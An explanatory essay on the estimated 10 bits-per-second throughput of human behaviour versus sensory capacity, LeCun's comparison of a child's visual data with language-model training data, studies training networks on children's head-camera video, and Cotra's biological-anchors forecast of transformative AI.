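**2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second**

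Typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when they copy random letters. Meister told The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, that 10 bits corresponds to about 1,000 different strings of letters the typist could produce in the next second.

Slow finger movements can't be the whole explanation, because people also take in information slowly when they don't have to move much. In the memory sport Speed Cards, contestants study a shuffled deck and later recall its order. The 2018 record holder studied the cards for 12.74 seconds. A deck has 52! (about 2²²⁶) possible orders, so the contestant took in about 226 bits at nearly 18 bits per second. In another event, the record holder memorised 1,467 random binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second.

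Blindfolded Rubik's cube contests separate looking from moving. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the contestant spent about 5.5 seconds inspecting the cube and the rest solving it from memory. The cube has about 2⁶⁵ arrangements, so the contestant took in 11.8 bits per second during the inspection. Contestants typically spend about as long inspecting as solving, which they wouldn't do if their hands were much slower than their perception.

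These are some of the other rates that Zheng and Meister collected:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top level | about 7 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10 to 12 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Speaking, in 17 languages | 39 |
| Recognising objects at a glance | 30 to 50 |

The figure of 10 bits per second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, because the measurements range from about 5 to 50. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* reports a newer result near the bottom of this range, 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second for people pointing with a computer mouse.

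### From a billion bits to ten

On the sensory side of the comparison, a single cone's voltage varies over about 100 millivolts, with about 1 millivolt of noise, so the signal is 100 times the noise in voltage and 10,000 times in power. Its bandwidth of about 20 hertz allows 40 independent measurements per second. By the formula for noisy measurements, each one carries ½ log₂(10,001), or about 6.6 bits, so a cone can transmit roughly 270 bits per second.

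Together, six million cones can transmit 1.6 billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister leave out the rods because everyday vision relies almost entirely on cones.

The optic nerve carries much less. Experiments on many species have found that a spike conveys about 2 bits. Very strong stimuli can make ganglion cells fire about 50 times a second on average, so a million fibres can carry at most about 100 million bits per second. A high-definition film streams at about 5 million bits per second, according to Zimmer (2024) in The New York Times.

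| Stage | Calculation | Bits per second | Multiple of a typist's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cone | 40 × 6.6 | 270 | 27 |
| All the cones in one eye | 6 million × 270 | 1.6 billion | 160 million |
| One optic nerve, at most | 1 million × 50 × 2 | 100 million | 10 million |
| Typist | 10 × 1 | 10 | 1 |

Zheng and Meister round the cones' total to a billion bits per second and divide it by the 10 bits per second of behaviour, which gives 10⁸. They call this ratio the sifting number and suggest that it may be the largest unexplained number in brain science. A single cortical neuron, firing a few times a second, can transmit about as much information as the whole person does.

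The ratio compares the eye's maximum capacity with people's actual output. The eye would transmit 1.6 billion bits per second only if every cone received a bright, fast flicker unrelated to its neighbours'. In natural scenes, nearby points tend to look alike. Zheng and Meister acknowledge that sensory neurons rarely work at full capacity, and people don't usually type at championship speed either.

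The guinea pig recordings imply a lower output for the human eye, roughly 10⁷ bits per second according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026). That is still a million times a typist's output, rather than a hundred million times, and it doesn't depend on the cones' theoretical maximum.

Much of the gap arises because the early visual system works in parallel while thought is serial. V1 has about 10,000 modules, which simultaneously analyse different small patches of the scene. But people can follow only one conversation at a party, and even chess grandmasters consider moves one at a time. Meister told Scientific American that the gap would be smaller if people could have 1,000 thoughts in parallel. At 10 bits per second each, those thoughts would reduce the gap from 10⁸ to 10⁵. He considers it a deep mystery why people can't think this way.

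### Could the brain absorb more than it shows?

A person might store far more from a scene than they can type or say. Zheng and Meister first consider photographic memory. Anyone who could memorise a page at a glance should win every memory contest, but the champions take in only about 5 to 18 bits per second. A 1970 report described a person who could mentally combine two patterns of random dots seen on different days. Each pattern had 100 by 100 dots and was visible for two minutes, which implies nearly 100 bits per second. Zheng and Meister doubt the report because they know of no later study that supports it.

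They also discuss an artist who drew a detailed city after a 45-minute helicopter ride. Suppose he had correctly placed 1,000 buildings, each in one of 1,000 styles. Each building would convey 10 bits, for a total of 10,000 bits in 2,700 seconds, or about 4 bits per second.

A harder objection is that the brain may learn from images unconsciously. Millions of images fall on a young animal's retina, and experience adjusts the connections in its visual cortex. To estimate how much information this takes, Zheng and Meister use a 1978 experiment in which kittens grew up surrounded by vertical black and white stripes. The kittens could tilt their heads, so they saw edges within perhaps 20 degrees of vertical on either side, a range of 40 degrees instead of the usual 180. If a kitten's brain adapted perfectly to this change, it learned:

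**log₂(180 ÷ 40) ≈ 2 bits**

The number is small because the statistics of natural images are about the same everywhere in the visual field. An animal that learns which edges are common in one place doesn't have to relearn this elsewhere. The visual system takes advantage of this by repeating the same cell types. The human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and a change to one gene can alter the connections of a whole type at thousands of sites. Convolutional networks save parameters in the same way.

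Knowing which angles to expect could save the kitten 2 bits each time it encoded an edge. Describing the new range itself takes about 15 bits, because its centre and width, given to the nearest degree, each have 180 possible values. That is still tiny compared with what the kitten's eyes took in.

The example covers only simple statistics, and an animal also has to learn what particular things look like. Artificial networks suggest that this takes much more information. ResNet-12, the network in the honeybee comparison, applies the same filters at every position but still has 12.4 million parameters, all learned from photographs. Many of them may be redundant, and an animal may inherit some of this knowledge, since the human genome can hold up to 6 billion bits. Even so, the kitten example doesn't show how much an animal learns from experience beyond these statistics. Zheng and Meister accept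 that subconscious learning could in principle exceed 10 bits per second, but argue against it on the grounds that there is no convincing proposal for how it would work.

### A fly's steering

Information also seems to drop steeply between an insect's eyes and its behaviour. In a 2010 experiment, researchers held fruit flies in place, rotated the scene around them and measured how hard each fly tried to turn. Zheng and Meister calculated from the published recordings that the flies' steering carried 0.62 bits per second of information about the rotation. H1, a single neuron in flies' visual systems that responds to this kind of motion, carries about 100 times as much. A fruit fly photoreceptor can carry about 200 bits per second, over 300 times the steering's rate.

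A fly in free flight also controls its height, speed and tilt, and probably steers better than one that can't move. But even if its behaviour carried 100 times as much information as the steering of the fly that can't move, that would be about 60 bits per second, less than a third of one photoreceptor's maximum.

Zheng and Meister asked other researchers and found no attempt to measure the throughput of a whole fly. They also report very little research on throughput in other species. The evidence is good that people act on a tiny fraction of the information their senses can carry, but the evidence that flies do too is slight. We don't know whether animals with sharper senses have higher throughput, and finding out would require comparable measurements from many species.

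### What the ten bits leave out

Estimated rates for speech and reading are several times higher than the limit of 10 bits per second, but these estimates don't fully account for the redundancy in language. In a study of 17 languages, researchers calculated a rate of 39 bits per second from the sounds of speech, using little of the wider context that helps a listener predict the next word. For example, "protein" is a fairly rare word, but it is much less surprising after a remark about eating more fish.

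Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, used a large language model to estimate how surprising each word was in recorded English conversations, given the previous 128 tokens, or over half a minute of speech. In about 55,000 uninterrupted stretches of twelve words, each word carried 4.04 bits on average, and the speakers conveyed 13.2 bits per second. The true figure could be lower, because gestures and shared surroundings may help listeners predict better than the model, or higher if listeners' attention drifts. They stress that 13 bits per second is an average for casual conversation and not a limit on speech.

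The reading figure may be too high for a different reason. It assumes that a reader takes in seven to nine new letters during each eye pause of 200 to 250 milliseconds. At five letters a word, that is 336 to 540 words a minute, but Xie and Alanwar give an average of 238 for non-fiction. At that speed and 1 bit per letter, reading conveys about 20 bits per second.

Recognising objects at a glance is harder to reconcile with a limit of ten bits per second. In a 1956 experiment, people saw 16 line drawings for half a second, and most could name two of them. If each name is a choice among 1,000 common nouns, two names carry about 20 bits, which is a rate of 40 bits per second. The experiment doesn't show that anyone could sustain this rate beyond the half second.

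Another criticism is that the measure ignores everything the task doesn't score. For instance, Xie and Alanwar point out that the figure of 39 bits per second for speech excludes the identity and mood that a speaker's voice also reveals. Counting them would raise the total by an amount that is hard to estimate, because a speaker's identity stays the same throughout a conversation and mood usually changes slowly.

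The most serious objection concerns movement. Xie and Alanwar describe a published comment by Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, who accept that the limit seems to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski argue that movement control occupies most of the neurons in the central nervous system and accounts for most of a person's information throughput. Someone walking over rough ground constantly adjusts many muscles, and most of these adjustments matter for staying upright.

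Paradromics, a company that develops brain implants, roughly estimates that body movement carries about 465 bits per second. It divides the body into 14 groups of joints, each with 10 possible positions, and samples them 10 times a second. Each position takes 3.3 bits to describe. The calculation treats every joint as independent of the others and of its own position a tenth of a second earlier. Real joints aren't independent in either way, so this assumption inflates the estimate, just as counting 5 bits for every keystroke does. But people control many joints far more finely than in 10 steps, so the true number could be higher or lower. Nobody seems to have measured it.

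Zheng and Meister can accept much of this criticism. They distinguish an "outer brain", which handles fast sensory and motor signals, from an "inner brain", which uses a few selected bits to decide what to do. Balancing on rough ground would mostly involve the outer brain. On this view, 10 bits per second describes the pace of deliberate choices, and calling it the throughput of a whole person is misleading. Even if movement carried 465 bits per second, the cones in one eye could still carry over three million times as much.

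Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, explains the low rate similarly. The rate measures how quickly a person chooses among possible outcomes. Someone solving a Rubik's cube makes only a few choices per second, such as which face to turn next. Turning the face requires precise finger movements, a steady grip and constant corrections by touch and sight, but these all carry out a choice that is already counted. Language also relies on knowledge that the speaker and listener share, which lets a short sentence convey a great deal.

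Jiang writes about brain-computer interfaces, devices that read signals from the brain or send signals into it. Some people hope these devices will send thoughts to a computer much faster than speech or typing can. Zheng and Meister predict that such a device would still carry only about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would serve its user just as well. Jiang is less definite, because the existing measurements all come from people using their bodies. They leave open whether plans or ideas flow faster inside the brain, and how much faster. Jiang does expect diminishing returns from faster interfaces, because a person still has to form an intention and confirm it.

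Jiang also notes that a device may need to record far more neural data than it outputs. The signal for an intended word is spread across many noisy neurons, so recording more of them makes decoding more reliable, even if the final text carries only tens of bits per second. A low output rate therefore doesn't mean the output was simple to produce.

### Bits in, bits out and the work between them

The amount of information entering and leaving a system doesn't determine how much computation happens in between. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, takes in a picture of 1.2 million bits and returns a 10-bit label. Other networks do the same job with very different amounts of computation. ResNet-50 uses about ten times as much as EfficientNet-B0 and is less accurate.

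Chess is a clearer example, because both the input and the output are tiny. A position fits into fewer than 200 bits:

- One bit for each of the 64 squares records whether it is occupied.
- There are at most 32 pieces, and each is one of 12 kinds (six types in two colours). That takes 3.6 bits per piece, or 115 bits in total.
- Another 9 bits record whose turn it is, which castling moves are still allowed and whether a pawn can be captured *en passant*.

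The total is 188 bits, leaving aside the rules for draws that depend on earlier moves. The answer is a move, which takes 12 bits, 6 for the starting square and 6 for the finishing square, plus 2 more if a pawn reaches the far end and the player has to choose a new piece.

A program can pick a random legal move with very little computation. In three minutes Deep Blue could examine 36 billion positions, which would take an ordinary computer almost 6×10¹⁴ instructions. Searching for an hour would take 20 times as much work on the same 188 bits and still produce only one move. The search has a limit in principle, because 188 bits can distinguish only about 4×10⁵⁶ positions, but no machine could examine them all. A machine with the best move for every position stored in memory could look up the answer without searching.

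The input rate does set a minimum on computing power, since a machine has to read whatever input it uses. The cones in two eyes can provide about 480 million measurements per second, and one operation on each would take about 5×10⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is two million times higher. The minimum is therefore too low to help choose between estimates of the brain's computing power.

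Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that communication between neurons in the human cortex uses 35 times as much energy as computation. If that is right, scaling up a retina estimate by energy use mostly compares how much energy the retina and the brain use to send signals.

Zheng and Meister point out that the human prefrontal cortex, which helps to plan and choose actions, has about as many neurons as V1. If the number of neurons needed depended on the information rate, the prefrontal cortex should be tiny. So the low rate of behaviour is not enough to support the claim, made in the forum argument about large animals, that thinking takes little computing power and most of the brain is there to process sensory input. Some parts of thinking may still need little computing power. Zheng and Meister mention a simulated circuit of just 2,000 neurons that reproduces many features of how monkeys make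 simple visual decisions.

Zheng and Meister speculate that these neurons are there to switch between tasks. Making tea involves about 45 subtasks, each needing different sensory information and different muscle commands. The prefrontal cortex might contain thousands of small modules for such tasks, even though a person uses only a few at a time. A compute estimate based on information rates would be almost zero for this region, while one based on neurons would be about the same as for V1. Most experiments on the region can't show which estimate is closer to the truth, because they use very simple tasks, such as a mouse repeatedly choosing between the same two stimuli.

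## A child's visual experience as training data

People act on very little of what they see, but they might learn from much more of it. Training a neural network on more examples takes more computation. If a child becomes intelligent by learning from nearly everything the eyes send to the brain, then sensory capacity gives a rough estimate of the data, and therefore the training compute, that a machine needs for general intelligence.

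Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, is the best-known advocate of the claim about data. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in late 2025, and his new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. It builds "world models", which learn from real-world data such as video to predict what will happen next and use those predictions to choose actions.

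### LeCun's count

In lecture slides from April 2026, LeCun (2026) compares a four-year-old with a large language model:

- The child has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 58 million seconds.
- The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres, which carry about 1 byte (8 bits) per second each.
- Multiplying these gives about 1.15×10¹⁴ bytes, or 115 terabytes.
- The language model trains on about 3×10¹³ tokens, which are words or parts of words. At 3 bytes each, they come to 0.9×10¹⁴ bytes.

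Reading that much text would take a person 400,000 years at nine hours a day. LeCun made the same comparison at a Paris conference in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*.

In slides from March 2024, LeCun (2024) estimated that the child received 58 times as much data as the model, assuming 10 bytes per second for each fibre and 10¹³ tokens of 2 bytes each. Two years later the estimated ratio was 1.3, mostly because the assumed fibre rate had been cut to 1 byte per second, and partly because collections of text had grown. The lower rate is better supported, since recordings from guinea pigs imply an average of about 10 bits (just over 1 byte) per second for each fibre.

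The child's total is only 1.3 times that of the text, so a slightly larger training set can exceed it. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay, lists an open model that trained on 40 trillion tokens. At 3 bytes each, that is 1.2×10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than the child's total. *On the efficiency of human intelligence* (2023) calculates how fast a child would have to take in data to match a model's training data. For a Llama model with 65 billion parameters, the rate was 474,000 bits per second over three years. To match LeCun's current figure for text, a four-year-old would need 12.5 million bits per second, and he estimates that the optic nerves carry 16 million.

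### A hundred terabytes or seventy megabytes

Zheng and Meister estimate a rate of 10 bits per second for human behaviour. At that rate, the same 58 million seconds come to 580 million bits, or about 72 megabytes. LeCun's total is 1.6 million times larger.

LeCun's figure is the amount of data that the eyes send to the brain, including repeated views of the same things. It is an upper limit on what a child could learn from sight. The smaller figure is the information that a person's choices would convey over the same hours at an adult's pace, which a baby can't match. Neither figure measures what the child has learned. Zheng and Meister doubt that people absorb information much faster than they act on it, but nobody has measured this for a child learning to see.

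LeCun also counts text at the size it takes up in storage, although text compresses well. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* corrects for this by allowing about 4 bits per token. It also uses the guinea pig rate for each fibre and assumes that the second eye adds only 20% more information, because both eyes see mostly the same scene. The essay's own totals are for a 12-year-old. The last two rows below apply its compressed text, from 40 trillion tokens, to a four-year-old:

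| Way of counting | Child by age four (bytes) | Text (bytes) | Child ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2024 | 1.2×10¹⁵ | 2×10¹³ | 58 |
| LeCun, 2026 | 1.2×10¹⁴ | 9×10¹³ | 1.3 |
| Measured retinal output, compressed text | 9×10¹³ | 2×10¹³ | 4 |
| Behaviour at 10 bits per second, compressed text | 7×10⁷ | 2×10¹³ | 1/280,000 |

The third row still overstates how much distinct visual data a child receives. The retina removes some redundancy before it sends a signal, but it can't remove the repetition of spending an afternoon in one room.

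### From data to training compute

The computation a network needs depends on how many tokens it processes, not on their size in bytes. A vision-language model that uses 576 tokens per picture would process 33 billion tokens if it took in one picture for every second a four-year-old had been awake. That is about a thousandth of the number in LeCun's text. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel gives a similar figure of tens to hundreds of billions of tokens for all the sensory data a person receives before adulthood.

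*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* suggests instead that a 12-year-old's non-language experience may contain at least as many tokens as the largest text collections. To match them, the child would have to take in about 200,000 tokens per second, or 70 pictures per second even at 2,880 tokens per picture. The claim is plausible if experience is measured in bits but hard to defend if it is measured in tokens. A network trained for one pass over a child's visual experience might therefore need far less training compute than a language model of the same size.

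The size of the network matters too, because a larger one needs less data to reach the same accuracy. A 2022 study nicknamed Chinchilla fitted this formula to language models:

**loss = E + A ÷ N^0.34 + B ÷ D^0.28**

Loss is the model's prediction error, N is its number of parameters and D is the number of tokens it trains on. E, A and B are constants. The human brain has around 150 trillion synapses, perhaps 15 times the number of parameters in one of the largest language models. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives this as part of the reason people learn from so little text.

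Dwarkesh Patel replies that size can't explain most of the difference. Even an infinitely large network would only remove the formula's middle term, which depends on the number of parameters. When a model divides its training compute in the best way between parameters and data, that term is about 0.8 times the last one, which depends on the amount of data. Without the middle term, the last term could be 1.8 times as large at the same loss, so the model would need roughly eight or nine times less data (1.8^(1/0.28)). Dwarkesh estimates that people learn from thousands to millions of times less data than the models do, so he thinks they follow a different curve. The formula describes one kind of network learning from text, and nobody knows how well it applies to brains. But if learning systems can differ this much, the amount of data a child receives doesn't determine how much a machine needs.

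### Cannell's table of brains and machines

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, set out in 2022 to rank animals and AI systems on a single scale. His measure is the total number of operations a system performs while it learns. For a brain, he multiplies the operations per second by the time the animal takes to mature, or by about 30 years for a person. He argues that intelligence rises roughly in line with this total, as long as the system learns efficiently. A separate column gives the number of bits each system takes in. These are some of his rows:

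| System | Operations while learning | Bits of input |
|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 10¹¹ | 10⁸ |
| Honeybee | 10¹⁷ | 10¹² |
| AlexNet (image classifier, 2012) | 5×10¹⁷ | 2×10¹⁰ |
| Lizard | 10¹⁹ | 10¹³ |
| Cat | 2×10²¹ | 10¹³ |
| Raven | 2×10²² | 10¹⁴ |
| GPT-3 (language model, 2020) | 3×10²³ | 5×10¹² |
| Human | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁶ |

For the honeybee, he assumes a billion synapses that each perform 100 operations per second. The bee matures in about 10 days, or roughly a million seconds, which gives 10¹⁷ operations. Its eyes have about 10,000 facets, and at 100 bits per second each they deliver 10¹² bits in that time. For the cat, he multiplies 1.2 billion neurons by an assumed 1,000 synapses per neuron, 100 operations per second and 20 million seconds.

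Cannell's total for the bee agrees fairly well with Eleni Shor's estimate. Her 1.3×10¹⁰ FLOP/s would come to 1.3×10¹⁶ FLOP over a million seconds, an eighth of Cannell's total. The two estimates aren't independent, because both start from a billion synapses.

Cannell's estimate of the bee's visual input looks much too high. The rate per facet is reasonable for bright, flickering light, since it is about half of what a fruit fly photoreceptor can carry. But a worker bee spends most of its first two weeks or so as an adult inside a dark hive, where its eyes transmit little. Cannell also counts visual input both day and night.

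Cannell gives the lizard, the cat and the raven the same visual input as the bee, a million bits per second. Their totals in this column differ only because they take different lengths of time to mature, so the column can't show whether animals with greater sensory capacity are more intelligent.

In the table, more bits of input also do not always mean more operations. GPT-3 took in half as many bits as the lizard but needed 30,000 times as many operations. The bee performs 100,000 operations per bit of input, a person a billion and GPT-3 60 billion. Even if we knew exactly how many bits a child receives, we would have no standard rate for converting them into training compute.

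### People who cannot see or hear

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in a comment on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, arguing that abundant sensory data can't be central to explaining human intelligence. He recalled, without checking, that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, and that sight and hearing together make up more than 99.5%. Yet he thinks people born blind, and deafblind people, are about as capable as anyone else, except at tasks that directly need a sense they lack. He added that any graph comparing people's data with that of AI systems should include blind and deafblind people.

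Byrnes's percentages and LeCun's fibre rate imply that a child born blind would receive at most about 1.2×10¹² bytes by age four, around an eightieth of the language model's text. A deafblind child would receive half of that. Byrnes acknowledged that researchers disagree about how to count sensory data. The essay he was commenting on includes a guess that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might together add as much data as vision. If so, a blind child would still get about half the usual amount, and the argument would be much weaker.

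Dwarkesh Patel makes the same case and extends it to language. He estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens before adulthood. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer, and their intelligence is just as general. Gwern (2024) is more cautious in *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, and thinks that deaf or blind people do much worse at language tasks but often have normal fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

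None of the three cites a study for this, but the evidence from blindness is strong because so many people born blind have led intellectually demanding lives. The evidence from deafblindness is harder to interpret. Helen Keller, the most famous example, graduated from college and wrote a dozen books, but she lost her sight and hearing at 19 months. By then she had been awake for about 6,300 hours and, by LeCun's figures, had received 40% of a four-year-old's visual data.

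People born blind show that general intelligence doesn't require 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, but they don't show that it can develop from text alone, because a blind child still learns by moving around and handling objects. LeCun said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*) that intelligence needs grounding in some kind of reality, though a simulated one would do. The evidence from blindness therefore counts against his arithmetic more than against this wider view.

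### Networks trained on children's video

Researchers can also test what can be learned from a child's visual stream by training a neural network on head-camera video. Most have used SAYCam, for which three children wore a camera for an hour or two each week from about 6 to 32 months of age.

In 2023 Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake trained networks on about 200 hours of video from one child, without labels or speech. On average, their best networks scored about 70% as high on visual tests as a strong network trained on ImageNet. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues added language. They used 61 hours of recordings from one child to train a network to learn which pictures and words go together, as *EgoBabyVLM* (2026) describes. Given a word and four pictures from the child's recordings, the network chose the right picture 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

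Newer studies use more video or harder tests:

| Study | Hours of video | Share of a four-year-old's waking hours |
|---|---|---|
| Vong and colleagues, 2024 | 61 | 0.4% |
| *BabyVLM-V2*, 2025 | 138 | 0.9% |
| *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, 2025 | 194 | 1.2% |
| *EgoBabyVLM*, 2026 | 863 | 5.4% |

*On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) used automatic transcription to get seven times as much training data and repeated the word-learning experiment with each of the three children. A result from one child alone could depend on that child's home or on how the parents talked.

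*Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025) trained a video network on one child's recordings and describes two test sets. The first has 58,000 frames from the same child's video, sorted into 26 categories. The second, Toybox, shows objects such as toy giraffes and helicopters going through 12 kinds of movement or change, with 30 objects in each of 12 categories. Toybox is the harder test of generalization because its objects come from outside the child's home.

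*BabyVLM-V2* (2025) started from 478 hours of SAYCam and kept 138 for training. It dropped clips with unreliable transcripts and clips whose words had little to do with the picture. *EgoBabyVLM* used BabyView, a newer collection from 31 children, to train both a network that matches pictures with words and one that generates text.

So a small fraction of a childhood is enough for a network to learn the names of some everyday objects. At LeCun's rate, Vong's 61 hours correspond to less than half a terabyte. But a two-year-old can also stack blocks, follow instructions and work out where a ball has rolled, and a test of choosing one picture out of four measures none of these abilities. The network also couldn't control where the camera pointed, while the child looked at and reached for whatever was interesting.

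Repeated views of an object would add very little to a count of new information, but they may be more useful than that suggests. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025) uses head-camera recordings from 100 infants to study eight kinds of object they saw during meals. It proposes that seeing the same individual objects repeatedly helps infants generalise from few examples. A baby who has seen one cup from hundreds of angles has presumably learned something about how any cup's appearance changes as it turns.

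### Does text leave out what video teaches?

Lex Fridman raised the main objection in his 2024 interview with LeCun, which is that language is already compressed, so a byte of text may be worth far more than a byte of video. LeCun replied that language is only a rough representation of what people perceive and imagine. For example, a person picturing a water bottle after a quarter turn uses a mental model of the bottle that has nothing to do with words. He believes people get most of their knowledge from observing and interacting with the world.

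LeCun's own method gives another reason to distrust the byte count. Networks learn much less easily from video than from text, according to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), because a model can give a probability for every possible next word, but nobody knows how to do this usefully for every possible next frame. When a camera pans across a room, a system might predict that a wall will appear, but it can't predict the texture of the carpet. LeCun's design, JEPA, therefore learns a simplified description of each scene and predicts only that, leaving out details it couldn't have guessed. If a good learner discards most of what it sees, it learns from far less than 10¹⁴ bytes. According to The Next Web, LeCun accepts that a child's visual input is redundant but says it is dense with information about how the world works.

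So far, machines have needed more video than children do. V-JEPA 2, a model of this type, trained on more than a million hours of video, according to the summary of a 2025 paper quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* That is over 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake. LeCun says his company's video models can already detect when something physically impossible happens on screen.

Gwern calls the raw bit rate of the senses meaningless because most of the input is predictable. He adds that training on several kinds of data at once has not made models improve much faster with scale. Language models contain a lot of visual knowledge, and engineers can easily connect them to vision systems. Robots have benefited from language models, but training on robot data has not helped models with other tasks.

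Some of LeCun's claims about text now look wrong. In 2024 he told Fridman that language models could reason and plan only in a very primitive way, if at all. They have since become very good at mathematics and programming, and Observer reports that he considers them highly capable at coding. His argument is stronger for physical situations. GPT-6 Astra, for example, did far worse than people on Guo and colleagues' test of what can be inferred at a glance. But such models also train on images, so their weakness doesn't show what text alone lacks. They are also improving fast.

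LeCun's favourite example is driving, which a 17-year-old can learn in about 20 hours. As *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* points out, the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning about space, objects and other people. The essay shows how much earlier knowledge can matter by describing a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues altered a simple platform game so that players could no longer recognise objects such as ladders and enemies by sight. People took over 20 minutes to finish the altered game, compared with under 2 minutes for the original.

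Earlier experience doesn't account for the whole difference. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training data for their self-driving cars as a teenager has had, even counting all 16 years of the teenager's physical experience. Part of the reason may be that the network has to run on a computer inside the car. Tesla's widely installed computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most about 32 billion parameters, and a smaller network needs more data to reach the same accuracy.

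## From brain estimate to forecast: the biological anchors report and what followed

A network's size and the amount of data it trains on largely determine its training compute. In a draft report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used this relationship to turn an estimate of the brain's computing power into a date for transformative AI. Moravec had forecast only when computers as fast as a brain would become cheap, and left out training. But the hardware needed to train a system is related to the hardware needed to run it, as Carlsmith pointed out in his summary for Coefficient Giving.

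Cotra announced the work in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), warning that many of the numbers were still changing and that she had concentrated on the structure. She first estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and then when somebody could afford it.

### How much training a brain-sized model needs

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used a central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain. She raised it to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for a transformative model because the AI designs of the time seemed somewhat less efficient than the brain.

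Cotra next estimated the number of parameters. A typical network performs 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time it processes an input. Cotra thought that a model working at human speed would need to process an input 0.1 to 10 times a second, since people speak about 2.5 words a second and react in about a quarter of a second. From the resulting range, she chose about 30 FLOP/s per parameter. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would then have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters, roughly as many as the brain has synapses.

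She estimated training compute with this rule:

**training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8**

- F is the model's running compute in FLOP/s.
- H is the "effective horizon length", roughly how many seconds the model has to act before its trainers can tell whether a small change has improved it.
- P is the number of parameters. The last part of the formula, 1,700 × P^0.8, is the number of training examples, which Cotra extrapolated from earlier machine learning results.

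Cotra's own example was a model that learns unfamiliar video games as quickly as a person does. She guessed that it would have to be larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, and put it at 3×10⁹ parameters and 10¹¹ FLOP/s. The rule gives 6.5×10¹⁰ training examples. If each one lasts an hour, or 3,600 seconds, training takes about 2×10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $200 million in 2020. She thought this cost explained why nobody had trained such a model.

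The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback almost immediately. But people may learn quickly because evolution selected for that ability over many generations, and training a model to learn as quickly might take examples that last months or years. She therefore considered short, medium and long horizons, with medians of about 32 seconds, 9 hours and a year.

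She also considered three other biological quantities:

- **A lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra adjusted this upwards by several orders of magnitude, partly because she doubted that so little computation would be enough.
- **The genome.** The human genome holds about 7.5×10⁸ bytes. Cotra used this as the number of parameters and assumed a long horizon.
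- **Evolution.** Animals with neurons have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. With 10²⁰ of them alive at a time and 10⁵ FLOP/s each, the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. The last figure treats the average animal as a tiny worm.

The blogger Scott Alexander (2022), in *Biological Anchors*, lists the weight she gave to each:

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
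| Brain-sized network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3×10³³ | 10% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10%, as the research group Epoch AI explains, covers the possibility that all six are much too low.

### When somebody could pay for it

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the medium-horizon training run would have cost $300 quadrillion. Cotra expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. Over 25 years, each would halve ten times, cutting the cost by a factor of a million, to $300 billion in 2045.

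Cotra assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and that the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. With 3% annual growth from America's $21 trillion in 2020, that limit would be about $440 billion in 2045, enough to pay for the run. Combining all the anchors, she gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2031, a 50% chance by 2052 and an almost 80% chance by 2100.

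### A thousandfold error in the brain figure

The brain estimate enters the training rule twice, because a model with more running compute also has more parameters and so needs more examples. Suppose the true requirement is 10¹³ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁶:

- F is 1,000 times smaller.
- P is also 1,000 times smaller, so the number of examples falls by a factor of 1,000^0.8, or about 250.
- Training compute therefore falls by a factor of 1,000 × 250, or about 250,000.

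The short-horizon estimate would drop from 10³¹ FLOP to 4×10²⁵, and the medium-horizon estimate from 3×10³⁴ to about 10²⁹. An equal error in the other direction would raise them by the same factor. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power spans a factor of 10,000, which becomes a factor of about 16 million in training compute.

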